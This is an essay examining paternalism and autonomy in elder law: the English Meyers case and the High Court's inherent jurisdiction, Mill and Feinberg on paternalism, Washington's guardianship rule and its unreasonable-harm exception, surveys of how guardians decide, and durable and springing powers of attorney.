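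At the full hearing in February 2019, a psychiatrist specialising in old age confirmed that Mr Meyers had capacity. A social worker who had once suspected KF of coercing his father was now certain that KF was not doing so. Hayden agreed that Mr Meyers had capacity, and he had seen no evidence that KF had forced his father, physically or verbally, to act against his will.

### The High Court's safety net

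The power he used, the inherent jurisdiction, lets the High Court act where no statute provides a remedy. Pritchard-Jones, in *‘Palm Tree Justice’*, traces its modern use for adults to 1990, when the House of Lords needed a legal basis for sterilising a woman who could not consent. An old royal power over adults of unsound mind had ended thirty years earlier, and one judge thought only Parliament could replace it, but the majority disagreed. Over the next fifteen years, judges extended the inherent jurisdiction from medical treatment to where people lived and whom they saw, and from people without capacity to people under pressure from others.

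In *Re SA* (2005), a case about a possible arranged marriage, Mr Justice Munby said a court could protect vulnerable adults even if no mental disorder had taken away their capacity. They had to be under constraint, subject to coercion or undue influence, or for some other reason unable to make a free choice or give genuine consent. His other reasons included deception, pain, tiredness and shock. The court could act while it made inquiries if it reasonably believed that someone was in this position.

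The Mental Capacity Act came into force two years later, and it was unclear whether the older power had survived. In *DL v A Local Authority* (2012), the Court of Appeal decided that it had. DL was a man in his fifties who lived with his parents, aged 90 and 85, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Vulnerable adults still protected by High Court’s “great safety net”* (2012). The judges assumed, without deciding, that he had been violent to his parents, controlled their visitors and pressed his father to sign over the house. Both parents were assumed to have capacity at the start of the case. DL argued that people with capacity may choose to live in a risky or exploitative situation, and that a power to interfere would undermine their autonomy. The court replied that it could use the power to restore the autonomy he had taken from his parents.

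Lord Justice McFarlane wanted judges to be "facilitative, rather than dictatorial". 39 Essex Chambers' *DL v A Local Authority & Others* illustrates this with diners who cannot read a Japanese menu. A facilitative judge would send for an interpreter rather than order their dinner. Lord Justice Davis added that adults are entitled to be eccentric, obstinate and irrational, and that a court needs much more than a foolish decision before it interferes. But the court refused to limit judges' power to intervene to temporary orders that give someone room to think.

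### What the judge ordered, and why

Unlike the order in DL's case, which restrained the son, Hayden's order restrained the father. Hayden thought that KF's influence had prevented Mr Meyers from making "a truly informed decision". KF did not need to threaten anyone, because his neediness played on his father's love, guilt and sense of duty, and the two men had become so enmeshed that neither was fully autonomous. Mr Meyers said he would rather die because of KF than live without him, which Hayden found hard to reconcile with Mr Meyers's appetite for life. Hayden also held that the state had an obligation to protect Mr Meyers's life, and that the order was a proportionate interference.

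The final order stopped Mr Meyers from living with KF anywhere and restricted contact between them, but no longer required him to live in the care home. He could return to the bungalow with a suitable care package if KF no longer lived there, which Hayden thought the best outcome. Hayden refused to declare that the council had done its duty. He told it to find out whether a court could remove KF, and to help Mr Meyers get back in touch with his other children, who had given up on both men.

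Hayden dropped the care home requirement because of Article 5, the Convention right to liberty. On these facts, it would have allowed detention only if Mr Meyers was of unsound mind, and he plainly was not. Hayden said that his new order limited Mr Meyers's choices but not his liberty. Lawyers for both sides accepted this at the hearing, then changed their minds. They pointed out that KF was still in the bungalow, so in practice Mr Meyers might have no way to leave the care home. That seems a fair description of his position in February 2019, whatever the order said. Mr Meyers's barrister suggested making the orders against KF instead.

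The same difficulty affects the temporary order. The Court of Appeal had let it stand partly because there was some evidence of unsound mind and partly because it was an emergency. Pugh (2019) argues in *Emergencies and Equivocality Under the Inherent Jurisdiction* that this decision was flawed. Mr Meyers was home by mid-March, according to Mental Health Law Online's page on the *Meyers* case. The page links to a newspaper report that he told the judge he was "living again".

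### How far the power reaches

Most judges since then have been more cautious. In September 2019 Mrs Justice Lieven considered the case of a 59-year-old man with a serious brain injury whose council wanted to stop him living with his wife. The council dropped the case after its own social workers gave evidence, as Local Government Lawyer's *High Court judge rejects application by council under inherent jurisdiction* reports, but she gave her reasons anyway. Physical disability and a complicated family life did not justify using the power, according to 39 Essex Chambers' *Judgment of Lieven J emphasises proper limits of the inherent jurisdiction* (2019). She called Mr Meyers's case "truly exceptional" because his council had so clearly done everything possible to protect him. This distinction is odd, since Hayden had refused to declare that the council had done enough.

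Pritchard-Jones describes several other refusals. That same month Mr Justice Cobb criticised orders that had kept a woman from living with her parents. He also held that a young man who accepted psychiatric treatment to avoid prison had faced a stark choice but had made it freely. In 2022 a judge refused to stop a young woman travelling to Brazil, despite fears that someone was grooming her. That year Hayden himself refused to impose treatment on a hospital patient who had capacity, and said that courts had no business telling people with capacity what was in their best interests. He made an exception for people whose will someone else had overborne.

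Judges have also used the power in new ways. In 2016 one ordered a father to let his adult daughter return from Saudi Arabia, where he was allegedly keeping her in a locked flat. The judge was careful to make no order against the daughter. In 2018 another judge authorised confining a man who had capacity as part of his conditional discharge from a psychiatric hospital. Pritchard-Jones thinks it is still unsettled whether a court can detain a victim of coercion who has capacity.

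She also points out that people under this power have fewer safeguards than people without capacity. Nobody has to identify the particular decision the person cannot make or the information they need to understand. There is also no equivalent of the section 4 checklist, which includes a duty to consider the person's wishes, so Mr Meyers might have had a stronger legal claim to have his views weighed if he had lacked capacity.

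### Mill's two arguments

John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that society may not force an adult to do something merely because it would be good for him. One of his reasons was that ordinary people know their own feelings and circumstances far better than anyone else can, and care more about how their lives go. He thought officials would probably interfere badly because they have to rely on general assumptions, which may be wrong or not fit the case.

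Hayden assumed that a man so keen to reach 100 could not really be willing to die for his son. But people who want to live a long time often still accept a serious risk for someone they love, and a man who served throughout the Second World War might be expected to know whether he would. Only Mr Meyers could say how bad it would be for him to break his promise to his wife.

A social worker may know more than he does about bedsores and sepsis, but that justifies telling him about them, which the council had already done. His changes of mind are a stronger objection to the claim that he knew his own good best. In October he wanted KF out, and he told the psychiatrist that he had protected KF "like a fool", so it is not obvious which of his opinions reflected that knowledge. Still, his later wish lasted from November to February, through two hearings and a stay in a warm, safe place. I would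 not expect someone whose judgement had briefly failed to hold on to a decision for that long.

Mill also argued that people develop perception, judgement and character by making choices, and do not exercise them when they follow someone else's plan. He wrote that a person's own way of arranging his life is best "because it is his own mode". On this view, a court could choose correctly for Mr Meyers and still take something valuable from him. The argument matters even at 97, because a blind man in a care home has few important decisions left to make, and this was probably the most important.

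English law does not let doctors operate on a capable adult who refuses surgery, even if the refusal might be fatal. A defender of the order could argue that protecting a man's life also protects his freedom, because a dead man makes no choices, but this argument would also justify such operations if it covered every choice that might be fatal. Mill reasoned in a similar way that the law should not enforce a contract in which someone sells himself into slavery, because the seller uses his freedom to give it all up. Mr Meyers, though, was risking death rather than choosing it, and under the order he had to live without the company he most wanted.

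### Was the choice his own?

Mill allowed some interference. If a man is about to step onto an unsafe bridge and there is no time to warn him, a passer-by may pull him back, because the man does not want to fall into the river. If the bridge is only risky, people should warn him and let him cross, unless he is a child, delirious, or too excited or absorbed to think properly.

The American philosopher Joel Feinberg developed this into a theory in *Harm to Self* (1986). Soft paternalism allows the state to stop someone harming himself when his conduct is "substantially nonvoluntary", or to intervene temporarily to find out whether it is. A broker who delays a suspicious payment while someone rings the customer is intervening temporarily in this way. Hard paternalism, which Feinberg rejected, overrides an informed and voluntary choice for the chooser's own good. He thought of an adult as sovereign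 over his own life, much as a state is over its territory, and so held that the benefits of interfering do not justify it.

Hayden's December order is fairly easy to defend as soft paternalism. Mr Meyers had nearly died ten weeks earlier, he had changed his mind about KF, and the judge had little time in a crowded list of urgent cases. By February the court had its evidence, and the order could count as soft paternalism only if KF's influence had made Mr Meyers's choice less than voluntary.

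It may have done. Munby had warned in *Re SA* that a close relative who appeals to affection or duty may need very little pressure to get his way. KF's behaviour had also helped to leave Mr Meyers with nobody else. Mr Meyers's eldest daughter had threatened that his other children would cut him off if KF stayed, and they had stopped seeing him, so he believed that KF was the only family he had left.

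But nearly everyone acts out of love and obligation, and a father who takes in a difficult son is not usually under undue influence. Influence makes a choice less voluntary when it works by deceiving someone, frightening him or wearing him down until he stops judging for himself. Mr Meyers knew what KF was like. He had locked KF out of his room and once tried to evict him, although Hayden noted that Mr Meyers had not recently been willing to ask KF to leave. In the care home he was away from KF most of the time, but KF visited regularly, and on most days that winter they sat together in the garden. Talking to Mr Meyers again about going home, after a period with less contact, would have tested the influence better than any evidence the judge had.

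Feinberg's theory gives the judge one more argument, because it requires a choice to be more fully voluntary when the harm is graver and harder to reverse, and no harm is graver than death. But a court can keep raising the requirement until anyone who makes a dangerous choice fails it. To avoid this, a judge needs evidence of a defect in the choice apart from its danger. Pritchard-Jones complains that courts have never said what would count. She calls the result "second-order paternalism", in which judges tell people that they are not making the decision they really want to make.

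### Autonomy among other people

Philosophers who defend relational accounts of autonomy would object to treating Mr Meyers as an isolated decision-maker whose son had interfered with his choices. People learn to run their own lives through relationships with others, and they can lose the ability the same way. Years of contempt may leave someone so unsure of her own judgement that she stops using it, even if she could still pass a capacity test. Hayden's description of Mr Meyers and his son as enmeshed fits this account well. Catriona Mackenzie and Natalie Stoljar's collection *Relational Autonomy* (2000) brought together much of the work on this view.

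It is less clear that such accounts support what the judge did. Under some of them, a person is autonomous if she trusts her own judgement and would still endorse the choice after thinking about it. Mr Meyers, who thanked the judge for speaking plainly and argued back, seems to meet this test easily. Other accounts are stricter. Marina Oshana holds that someone under another person's control is not autonomous even if she chose that life and approves of it. If a court adopted this view, people in bad relationships would lose the right to make decisions about them because the relationships were bad. Relationships also give people their commitments. Peter Jackson thought it pointless to imagine Mr B without his religious beliefs, and it seems no more useful to imagine Mr Meyers without his promise to his wife.

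The relational view is more persuasive about remedies. If isolation and dependence had narrowed his choices, the council could widen them by getting KF treated for his addiction and bringing the daughters back. Hayden urged the council to reunite the family, which is the part of his judgment closest to sending for an interpreter.

He could also have relied on a non-paternalistic reason. KF threatened carers, and Mill would have let the state stop him from harming other people. That would justify keeping KF away whenever carers came, but not the whole order, because Mr Meyers could have decided to live with KF without carers.

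### The insult

Another objection is that paternalism insults people, even when the paternalist is right about what is good for them. Seana Shiffrin argued in 2000 that a paternalist substitutes her judgement for another person's on a matter that is properly his to control, because she thinks hers is better. Jonathan Quong, in *Liberalism without Perfection* (2011), adds that she treats him as less than an equal, as someone who cannot be trusted to look after his own interests.

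The judge, Hayden, was courteous to Mr Meyers but still overrode his choice. He moved the hearing from London to Southend so that Mr Meyers could attend, and he praised his medals and his arguments. The ruling also raises a question of equal treatment, because it is hard to imagine a court stopping a healthy man of fifty from taking back an addicted and sometimes violent son. Hayden partly met this concern by rejecting the council's suggestion that blindness alone made Mr Meyers vulnerable. But Mr Meyers's age and poor health increased the danger, which weighed heavily in the judge's decision.

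One reply is that an accurate judgement is not an insult. If KF really had taken over his father's will, saying so would be no more insulting than telling someone he has been swindled. This reply again depends on the evidence of influence. Another reply is that saving a life matters more than avoiding an insult. That may be right, but it is an argument for hard paternalism and needs its own defence.

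### Conly's defence of coercion

Sarah Conly argues in *Against Autonomy* (2013) that the state may sometimes stop competent adults from acting against their own long-term goals. She relies on research showing that people are bad at pursuing their goals. They underestimate their own risks and give too much weight to the near future, and warnings don't correct these errors. If someone wants a long, healthy life and smokes anyway, she thinks the state may help by banning cigarettes. She would allow such a measure only if the conduct really conflicts with the person's own long-term goals, the measure works, its benefits exceed its costs, and no more efficient measure is available. She does not think this is insulting, because everyone has the same weaknesses and the law would apply to everyone.

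Conly wants the state to correct people's choice of means and leave their ends to them, so her theory does not give a judge authority to rank Mr Meyers's ends for him. He wanted to reach 100, and going home to KF made that less likely. But he also wanted to keep his promise and live with his son, and he had decided which of these conflicting goals mattered more. Conly's reply to the charge that paternalism is insulting also fails here, because the order applied to one man. The harms of the order must include his unhappiness in a home where, he said, the other residents all had dementia.

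Hard paternalism could justify the February order only on the simpler ground that Mr Meyers's life was worth more than his choice. Hayden came close to saying this when he wrote that preserving life will always weigh heavily. The courts do not accept that reason when a capable patient refuses an operation, and Hayden did not explain why a decision about a home should be different. The order against KF that Mr Meyers's barrister proposed would have been easier to justify, at least while carers needed to visit. It would still have been paternalistic if its purpose was to separate Mr Meyers from a son he wanted to live with. Pritchard-Jones doubts that Mr Meyers would have noticed much difference between the two orders.

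### When capacity is gone

The woman with moderate dementia who thinks she can sell her house and still sleep there is in a different position. Her son understands better than she does what the sale would mean, so Mill's argument that people know their own interests best no longer justifies leaving the final decision to her. It is still a good reason to consult her, because she knows best whether she is frightened at night or likes her neighbours. Choosing also keeps some of its value as long as she can make any choices, such as which pictures to take with her. By the end, Claire Conroy could exercise almost none of the abilities Mill cared about, and the only important choices left to respect were ones she had already made.

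Stopping the sale would be soft paternalism, which Feinberg allows. But Feinberg's theory only explains why the son may step in, not what he should then decide for his mother. If he knows that she always put her garden before her comfort, but picks a flat because he would prefer one, he is overriding values that she formed freely. Correctly finding that she cannot weigh the decision does not insult her, but it would be insulting to then talk over her or treat her as unable to decide about lunch.

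All of this assumes that the finding of incapacity is correct. If it is wrong, someone has overruled a capable adult, and every objection to doing so applies in full, even if the decision is recorded as being in her best interests. Assessors are most likely to get it wrong by inferring incapacity from a choice that looks bad. The Law Commission rejected tests of that kind in 1995 because they penalise people for being unusual, and the Act protects unwise decisions for the same reason. An assessor can still make this mistake without noticing, by deciding that anyone who really weighed the risks would have chosen differently.

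A 2014 case that Pritchard-Jones discusses shows how hard this can be to avoid. PB had been married for many years to a man who left her behind on trips, and she lived with him in filthy conditions while her health got worse. A psychiatrist told the court that he found it difficult to judge what explained her choice. She might be putting her marriage before her own wellbeing, which would be unwise but not a result of mental impairment, or the explanation might be her husband's influence or her impairment. The court concluded that she lacked capacity under the Act, so a judge could decide in her best interests whether she went on living with him.

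## American guardianship and its exception for harm

An American judge who finds that someone like PB lacks capacity can appoint a guardian to decide where she lives and to settle many later questions. Claire Conroy's nephew was her guardian when he moved her to a nursing home, though by his own account she had wanted to die in her own house. In Washington State today, a guardian who knew of that wish would have to follow it unless doing so would "unreasonably harm or endanger" her.

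### The uniform acts

Each American state writes its own guardianship law, but many borrow from model acts drafted by a national body, the Uniform Law Commission. The commission's first model guardianship provisions, in the Uniform Probate Code of 1969, gave the guardian of an adult the "same powers, rights and duties" as the parent of a child. A 1982 revision kept the comparison. Frolik and Whitton write in *The UPC Substituted Judgment/Best Interest Standard for Guardian Decisions* (2012) that judges in this period saw guardianship mainly as protection and expected guardians to do whatever was best.

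Comparing guardians to parents settled how much power a guardian had, but not how to use it. A New Mexico court took the comparison to mean that guardians had "exceedingly broad powers", including the power to seek a divorce on the person's behalf. The comparison also fits adults badly, because an 84-year-old has far more settled values for a guardian to follow than a small child has for a parent.

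In 1997 the commission told guardians to "consider the expressed desires and personal values of the ward" and also to act "at all times" in the ward's best interest. It did not explain what to do when the two conflicted. Early drafts had said that a guardian should "otherwise" act in the ward's best interest, which suggests that the guardian was to follow the ward's wishes first and turn to best interest if nobody knew them. The drafters replaced "otherwise" with "at all times" in January 1997. A later official comment told guardians to use best interest only when they could not find out what the ward wanted, but the act itself did not change, so a guardian who followed the comment risked breaking the law.

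Whitton and Frolik use the example of a widow called Esther to show how the wording can affect a guardian's decision. Esther has given large sums to protect endangered species and has often said that she would rather do that than leave an estate. After Esther has a stroke, her niece Helen becomes her guardian. Esther can afford to keep her carers at home or to keep giving, but not both. She could probably afford both assisted living and the gifts. Under the 1997 text, Helen might cut the gifts because staying at home is better for Esther. In Illinois and the District of Columbia, which put substituted judgment first, Helen might continue them.

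The National Guardianship Association, which publishes standards of practice for guardians, chose a rule between these two. Under it, guardians should do what the person would have done unless it would cause her "substantial harm". Helen might continue the gifts under this rule too, since Esther would still get adequate care in assisted living.

Most guardians had much less guidance than Helen. Whitton and Frolik's 2012 count covered 52 jurisdictions (the states, the District of Columbia and the US Virgin Islands). Of these, 28 had no general standard, and half of those 28 still compared guardians to parents. Another six mentioned only best interest, without explaining it, and 18 had some form of substituted judgment.

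### The 2017 rule, as Washington enacted it

The commission replaced its text again in 2017. According to the slide presentation *Uniform Guardianship, Conservatorship, and Other Protective Arrangements Act* (2019), Whitton and another law professor, David English, proposed the revision in 2013, and English chaired the drafting committee. Washington enacted the 2017 act in 2019, and it replaced the state's older guardianship law in 2022.

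The Washington State Legislature's *RCW 11.130.325 Duties of guardian for adult* requires a guardian to make the decision he reasonably believes the person would make if she were able. He works this out from her previous or current directions, preferences, opinions, values and actions, as far as he knows them or could reasonably find them out. Both what she says now and what she said years ago are therefore evidence, and the section does not rank one above the other. He may not substitute his own moral or religious values for hers.

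The guardian turns to the adult's best interests when he does not know what she would decide and cannot reasonably work it out, or when he reasonably believes her decision would "unreasonably harm or endanger the welfare or personal or financial interests of the adult". He must then consider information from professionals and from people with enough interest in her welfare, other information he thinks she would have considered, and whatever else a reasonable person in her circumstances would consider, including the consequences for others.

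Only harm to the person herself can trigger the exception. A guardian may consider the effect on her neighbours once he is deciding by best interests, but that effect does not justify setting aside her own decision unless she would have cared about it herself. The exception also requires that the guardian's belief be reasonable and that the harm be unreasonable, so a guardian who reasonably but wrongly concludes that a risk is unreasonable has still complied.

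English surrogates weigh the person's wishes and the risks together, under one checklist. In Washington, the guardian first decides whether the exception for unreasonable harm applies. If it does not, he must follow the person's wishes even when he thinks another choice would be better for her. If it does, her wishes lose their priority, and the list of best-interests factors does not expressly mention them. He can still take them into account as something she would have considered, and he still has a general duty to identify her preferences and involve her. But the first decision matters most to her, and neither this section nor the one on housing defines "unreasonable."

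### Where an 84-year-old should live

Suppose a woman of 84 with moderate dementia lives alone in a two-storey house. She has fallen twice this year. She bruised her hip on the back step, then later broke her wrist in the bathroom at night and lay there until a neighbour came in the morning. She soon forgets each fall, so she cannot weigh the danger of another. After a minor stroke at 78, when she still had capacity, she refused to move in with her sister and said she would take her chances. She says much the same now. Her nephew is her guardian, and a hospital social worker has told him that she should not go home alone.

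Under the Washington State Legislature's *RCW 11.130.330 Powers of guardian for adult*, the guardian must select the home he believes she would select, which is clearly the house. But substituted judgment does not always favour staying at home. Whitton and Frolik describe Jane, aged 85, who once helped a friend with Parkinson's disease move to assisted living and told her pastor that too many older women stay in their houses after it stops being safe. If Jane could no longer discuss moving, her guardian could reasonably conclude that she would approve of it.

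The nephew must now ask whether going home would unreasonably harm or endanger his aunt. He should compare a care home with the house as it could be made, because a bathroom rail, a bed downstairs, a wrist alarm and a carer twice a day would all change the risk from what it was on the night she broke her wrist. Whitton and Frolik make the same point with Betty, a 90-year-old who needs oxygen and lives in a lakeside cabin where the power often fails. Her daughter, looking only at best interest, moves her into town, whereas a guardian using substituted judgment might have bought a generator so that Betty could stay.

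Even with the rail and the carer, the woman of 84 may fall again, and a broken hip could kill her. Whether that rules out living at home depends on what "unreasonably" means. If the nephew takes it to cover any risk that a sensible person would not run, he would probably move her. If he takes it to cover only risks out of proportion to what she gets from living at home, judged by her own values, she would probably stay, because she has known for years that living alone is risky and has preferred it anyway.

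The first reading is hard to accept. What a reasonable person would consider is already one of the best-interests factors, so on this reading her own decision would prevail only when it was sensible. According to a bill report by the Washington State Legislature (2024), people may seek a guardian for someone who is at significant risk of personal harm because she cannot adequately provide for her nutrition, health, housing or physical safety, or who is at significant risk of financial harm. Nearly everyone with a guardian is therefore already in some danger, so if danger were enough, best interests would decide almost every case and the main rule would rarely apply.

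But the second reading can make the exception too narrow. If a woman values her house more than her life, no risk to her life to keep the house is out of proportion by her own values, so the exception would never apply to her. The drafters must have meant the exception to cover some choices that the person would have made, because otherwise they could have stopped at substituted judgment.

A middle position seems closest to the text. As guardian, the nephew weighs the risk and the home as his aunt would, but treats a harm as unreasonable if it is grave and likely, or if he could prevent it without taking away what she cares about. On that view, he should let her go home with the rail, the alarm and the carers. If she starts walking out at night in January and nobody can be there to stop her, the exception probably applies. If she sends half the carers away and leaves her alarm in a drawer,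 it is much less clear whether it does, and two careful guardians could lawfully reach opposite decisions.

The association's phrase, "substantial harm", might give different results. A broken hip is plainly substantial harm, however much she wanted to be at home, so that rule leaves less room to treat a risk as worth taking. But the rule depends on whether following her wishes *would cause* the harm, and going home might not. Washington's "endanger" covers mere risk, which is another reason to read "unreasonably" strictly.

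A risk to her finances can also trigger the exception. The nephew could make the house much safer by paying someone to be there day and night, but if that would use up her savings in two years, he would have to consider whether it unreasonably endangered her financial interests.

### If he decides to move her

The housing section gives priority to a home where the aunt can see the people who matter to her and which meets her needs in the least restrictive way reasonably feasible. A small flat with a warden, near her neighbour, would come before a locked unit across the city. Under best interests, her nephew could not choose a place just because it has a bed.

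He can move her somewhere that restricts her from leaving or having visitors only if the move is in his guardianship plan, the court has permitted it, or he has given her and the others entitled to notice at least fourteen days' warning and nobody has filed an objection. The same conditions apply to selling her house. Within thirty days of any move, he must tell the court whether she had advance notice and whether she objected.

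Under the section, a care facility also may not detain anyone against her will, and a court order letting a guardian consent to such detention is void, except under the state's laws on involuntary treatment. The nephew may therefore choose a care home for his aunt, but if she insists on leaving, the home may not keep her there merely because he agreed. It is unclear how this fits with the rules for places that restrict leaving, though presumably they can accept residents who do not resist. The right to leave will also do little for the aunt if her nephew has sold the house, much as Mr Meyers could not go home while his son was in the bungalow.

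### What guardians say they do

Researchers have little evidence on how guardians make decisions. Whitton and Frolik's 2011 survey, which they believed was the first on what influences guardians, covered four states, none of which then had the new rule. Lawyers sent questionnaires to guardians in their client files, and an Indiana guardianship service gave them to its volunteers. Sixty of the 114 questionnaires came back. Forty-one were from Indiana, where the law compared guardians with parents, and 19 were from Georgia, Massachusetts and South Dakota, whose laws mentioned both the person's desires and her best interest.

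The guardians rated how much various things influenced them, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (a great deal). In both groups, the person's best interest and what she would want scored above 4. For health care and personal decisions, the Indiana guardians gave more weight to family harmony (3.68 against 2.28) and to what they would want in the person's place (4.24 against 3.24).

The gap between relatives and other guardians is more interesting. These are the answers for health care and personal decisions:

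| | Family guardians | Other guardians |
|---|---|---|
| Influence of what the person would want (average) | 4.76 | 4.43 |
| Influence of what the guardian would want in her place (average) | 4.49 | 2.95 |
| Used current conversations with her | 51% | 86% |
| Used her earlier written directions | 14% | 52% |
| Used what others said about her values | 29% | 81% |

Nearly all the relatives had known the person before becoming her guardian, while few of the other guardians had. Yet the other guardians more often asked her, read what she had written and talked to people who knew her. The relatives may have felt that they already knew the answer, or the person may never have written anything down. In either case, a relative who relies on what he would want himself may be following his own values while believing that he is following hers.

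Whitton and Frolik conclude that state law influences how guardians decide, but their survey only weakly supports this. About two thirds of the Indiana guardians were relatives, compared with about half in the other three states. In all four states, relatives gave more weight than other guardians to family harmony and their own preferences. Some of the difference between the states may therefore come from who replied. Results from one state also cannot be generalized to every state with a similar law.

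The survey also could not show what guardians do when the person's wishes and her best interest conflict. Guardians rated each consideration separately, so they could give both a 5 without choosing between them. And people do not always describe their own decisions accurately. Whitton and Frolik cite a study of 30 relatives of people with advanced dementia, in which 43 per cent said they based health care decisions on what the person would have wanted. After follow-up questions, the researchers classed only 7 per cent as using that standard alone.

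### Professional guardians at the end of life

A professional guardian is a paid official appointed by a judge, often because the person has no suitable relative or friend. Cohen, Wright and colleagues (2015) point out in *Guardianship and End-of-Life Decision Making* that substituted judgment may be impossible if the guardian never knew the person and nobody else can tell him about her. Critics have said that such guardians choose aggressive treatment even when it is unlikely to help, or leave the hardest decisions to a court.

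In *End-of-Life Decision Making and Treatment for Patients with Professional Guardians* (2019), Cohen, Benjamin and Fried read the medical records of 33 deceased patients who had professional guardians and received care from the Veterans Affairs system in Connecticut between 2003 and 2013. Guardians asked a court to review decisions for 33 per cent of the patients, and decisions were late for 42 per cent. In the last month of life, 29 per cent went into intensive care, had a breathing tube or underwent resuscitation, and 45 per cent received hospice care. The researchers thought these treatment rates were similar to those for older people generally.

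Court review and intensive treatment were both less common when there was information about what the person wanted. This gives some support to a rule based on the person's wishes, but the evidence is weak because it covers only 33 people. A guardian who takes the trouble to record the person's preferences may also be better at talking to doctors, and people who leave a record may be less likely to want intensive treatment.

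*Guardianship and End-of-Life Care for Veterans with Dementia in Nursing Homes* (Cohen, Han and colleagues, 2021), a larger study, matched each veteran who had a professional guardian to four without a guardian, by age, sex, race, severity of dementia and type of nursing home. All had died between 2011 and 2013. In the last thirty days of life, 17.5 per cent of those with guardians and 13.7 per cent of the others went into intensive care. After adjustment, the odds were 1.33 times as high for those with guardians, but the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 0.89 to 1.99, so the result is compatible with no difference or with odds almost twice as high.

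The researchers add that the rates were close partly because people without guardians received more intensive treatment than expected, so the study does not show that professional guardians decide well. Treatment rates also cannot show whether anyone got what they would have chosen, since some people want intensive care and others dread it. In addition, most veterans of that generation were men, and a guardian's choice about a ventilator is weak evidence of how the guardian would choose someone's home.

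### Full and limited guardianship

None of these standards applies to decisions the court has left with the person. Under a full guardianship, the guardian takes over all the personal decisions that the law allows a court to transfer. Under a limited guardianship, the judge lists the decisions the guardian may make, and the person keeps the rest. If the court had given the nephew power over his aunt's medical care but not her housing, he would have no authority over where she lived, however often she fell, so the scope of the order could matter more to her than the meaning of "unreasonably".

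Kohn and English (2022) write in *Protective Orders and Limited Guardianships* that judges use full guardianship too often. They argue that the 2017 act helps to discourage this by favouring limited guardianships and court orders that deal with a problem without appointing a guardian. They are not neutral, since English chaired the act's drafting committee and Kohn was its reporter, but they also think that further reforms are needed. The act promotes supported decision-making, which leaves the decision with the person, as another alternative, according to a resource page on the *Guardianship, Conservatorship, and Other Protective Arrangements Act*.

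Poor records make it hard to measure the overuse or tell whether a new law reduces it. In 2020 a survey by the National Center for State Courts found that courts had improved how they monitor guardians, especially with technology, but still critically needed staff and better data. Without that data, nobody can count how often guardians override a person's wishes because of the harm exception, or check whether those decisions were justified.

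By 2026 at least four states had enacted the 2017 act. Maine was the first, and its statute, as reproduced by LegalFix, contains the same rule and exception as Washington's. A Kansas version took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the Kansas Legislature's *Uniform Adult Guardianship and Protective Proceedings Jurisdiction Act* (2025). Idaho enacted the act in 2026, and it takes effect there in January 2027. Many more states have an older version of the uniform law. According to a summary for the Montana Legislature, nineteen states have some version of it. Colorado's legislators considered *House Bill 26-1100* (2026), which would replace the state's law on guardianship of adults with text from the Uniform Law Commission.

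The change is larger in some states than in others. In 2012, Maine and Idaho still compared guardians with parents, Washington mentioned only best interest, and Kansas had the double instruction of 1997. States also add protections. A committee of the Kansas Judicial Council recommended that when a guardian decides to withhold or withdraw life-sustaining treatment, a court should hold a hearing within 72 hours, appoint a lawyer for the person and require clear and convincing evidence that the legal conditions are met.

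Idaho has also changed the lawyer's role before a guardian is appointed. A lawyer appointed for someone facing guardianship used to represent her best interests, so he could argue for a guardian she did not want. He must now argue for what she wants, as far as he can find that out, according to the National Coalition for a Civil Right to Counsel's *Enacted UGCOPA Act clarifies guardianship counsel is client-directed* (2026). If the case is about control of her property instead, the judge can decide not to appoint a lawyer for her.

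## Powers of attorney, and brokers who notice a client's decline

A woman who does not want a judge to choose her guardian or conservator can choose an agent herself by signing a power of attorney while she still has capacity. The agent can then pay her bills, sell her shares or sign a lease for her. The arrangement is cheap because no court appoints the agent and usually no court supervises him. The lack of court involvement also makes it easy to abuse, and the only outsider who notices may be a stockbroker with no authority to make decisions for her.

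### Why an agent's authority used to end

For a long time, a power of attorney stopped working just when an ageing principal needed it. Under the common law of agency, an agent's authority comes from the principal, and he can do for her only what she could do for herself. Once she lost the capacity to make a binding contract, he could no longer make one for her. The rule also protected her, because nobody else took over watching, correcting and dismissing the agent when she could no longer do so.

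That made sense for a merchant whose agent sold cloth in a distant port, but it didn't help a widow who gave her son control of her bank account because she expected to decline. When she declined, he lost his authority and had to ask a court to appoint a conservator, the expense she had tried to avoid.

American states solved this with the durable power of attorney, which continues after the principal loses capacity. Under the Uniform Law Commission's earlier model act, a power was durable only if the document expressly made it so. The commission reversed this presumption in its *Uniform Power of Attorney Act* (2006), published under its older name, the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws. A power under the 2006 act is durable unless it expressly provides otherwise, because the drafters assumed that most people want protection against needing a guardian.

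Durability deals with one of the two reasons for the old rule, because the principal agrees in advance to what her agent will do later, much as she does with a will. But she still cannot supervise him once she has lost capacity. In *Understanding Duties and Conflicts of Interest*, Whitton (2013) cites the legal scholar Karen Boxx, who argued that agents need clear duties to make up for this lack of supervision. Whitton was the reporter for the 2006 act, so she is explaining a text she helped to write.

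A principal can still choose a non-durable power. Suppose a man signs one so that a friend can sell his car while he travels. He has a stroke abroad, and the friend sells the car later that day, before hearing about it. The sale still binds the man, because section 110 of the act keeps a non-durable power in force for an agent who acts in good faith without actual knowledge of the principal's incapacity. The same protection covers a buyer who does not know. Without it, anyone dealing with an agent would first have to check on the principal's health to be safe.

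Dementia develops gradually, so no single day marks the loss of capacity. A friend acting as agent for a man with dementia may see him lose bills and repeat himself, and strongly suspect that he can no longer manage his affairs. But suspicion is not actual knowledge, and the act defines good faith only as "honesty in fact", so an agent who would rather not find out could keep acting for him for months.

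### Waiting for proof of incapacity

Some people do not want anyone to have authority over their money until they need help. They can sign a springing power, which takes effect only when a stated event happens, usually their incapacity. The act's official comment cites a 2002 survey in which 23 per cent of lawyers said their clients preferred springing powers and 61 per cent said immediate ones. The comment suggests that people who choose a springing power want to keep their privacy and hope never to need a surrogate.

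Someone then has to establish that the principal has lost capacity. She can name a person to decide this, who can be the agent. If she names nobody, a doctor or psychologist must confirm in writing that an impairment prevents her from managing her property or business affairs. Her bills may go unpaid while her son looks for a doctor, and she may refuse to see one.

A springing power also treats incapacity as a single event, although a person can have capacity for some decisions and not others. The woman who believed she could sell her house and go on sleeping there may still be able to pay her gas bill without trouble. Her son gets authority over both the house and the bill if a doctor certifies her incapacity, and over neither if the doctor declines. The power of attorney does not take away her right to pay the bill herself, but a bank that has seen the certificate may hesitate to follow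 her instructions.

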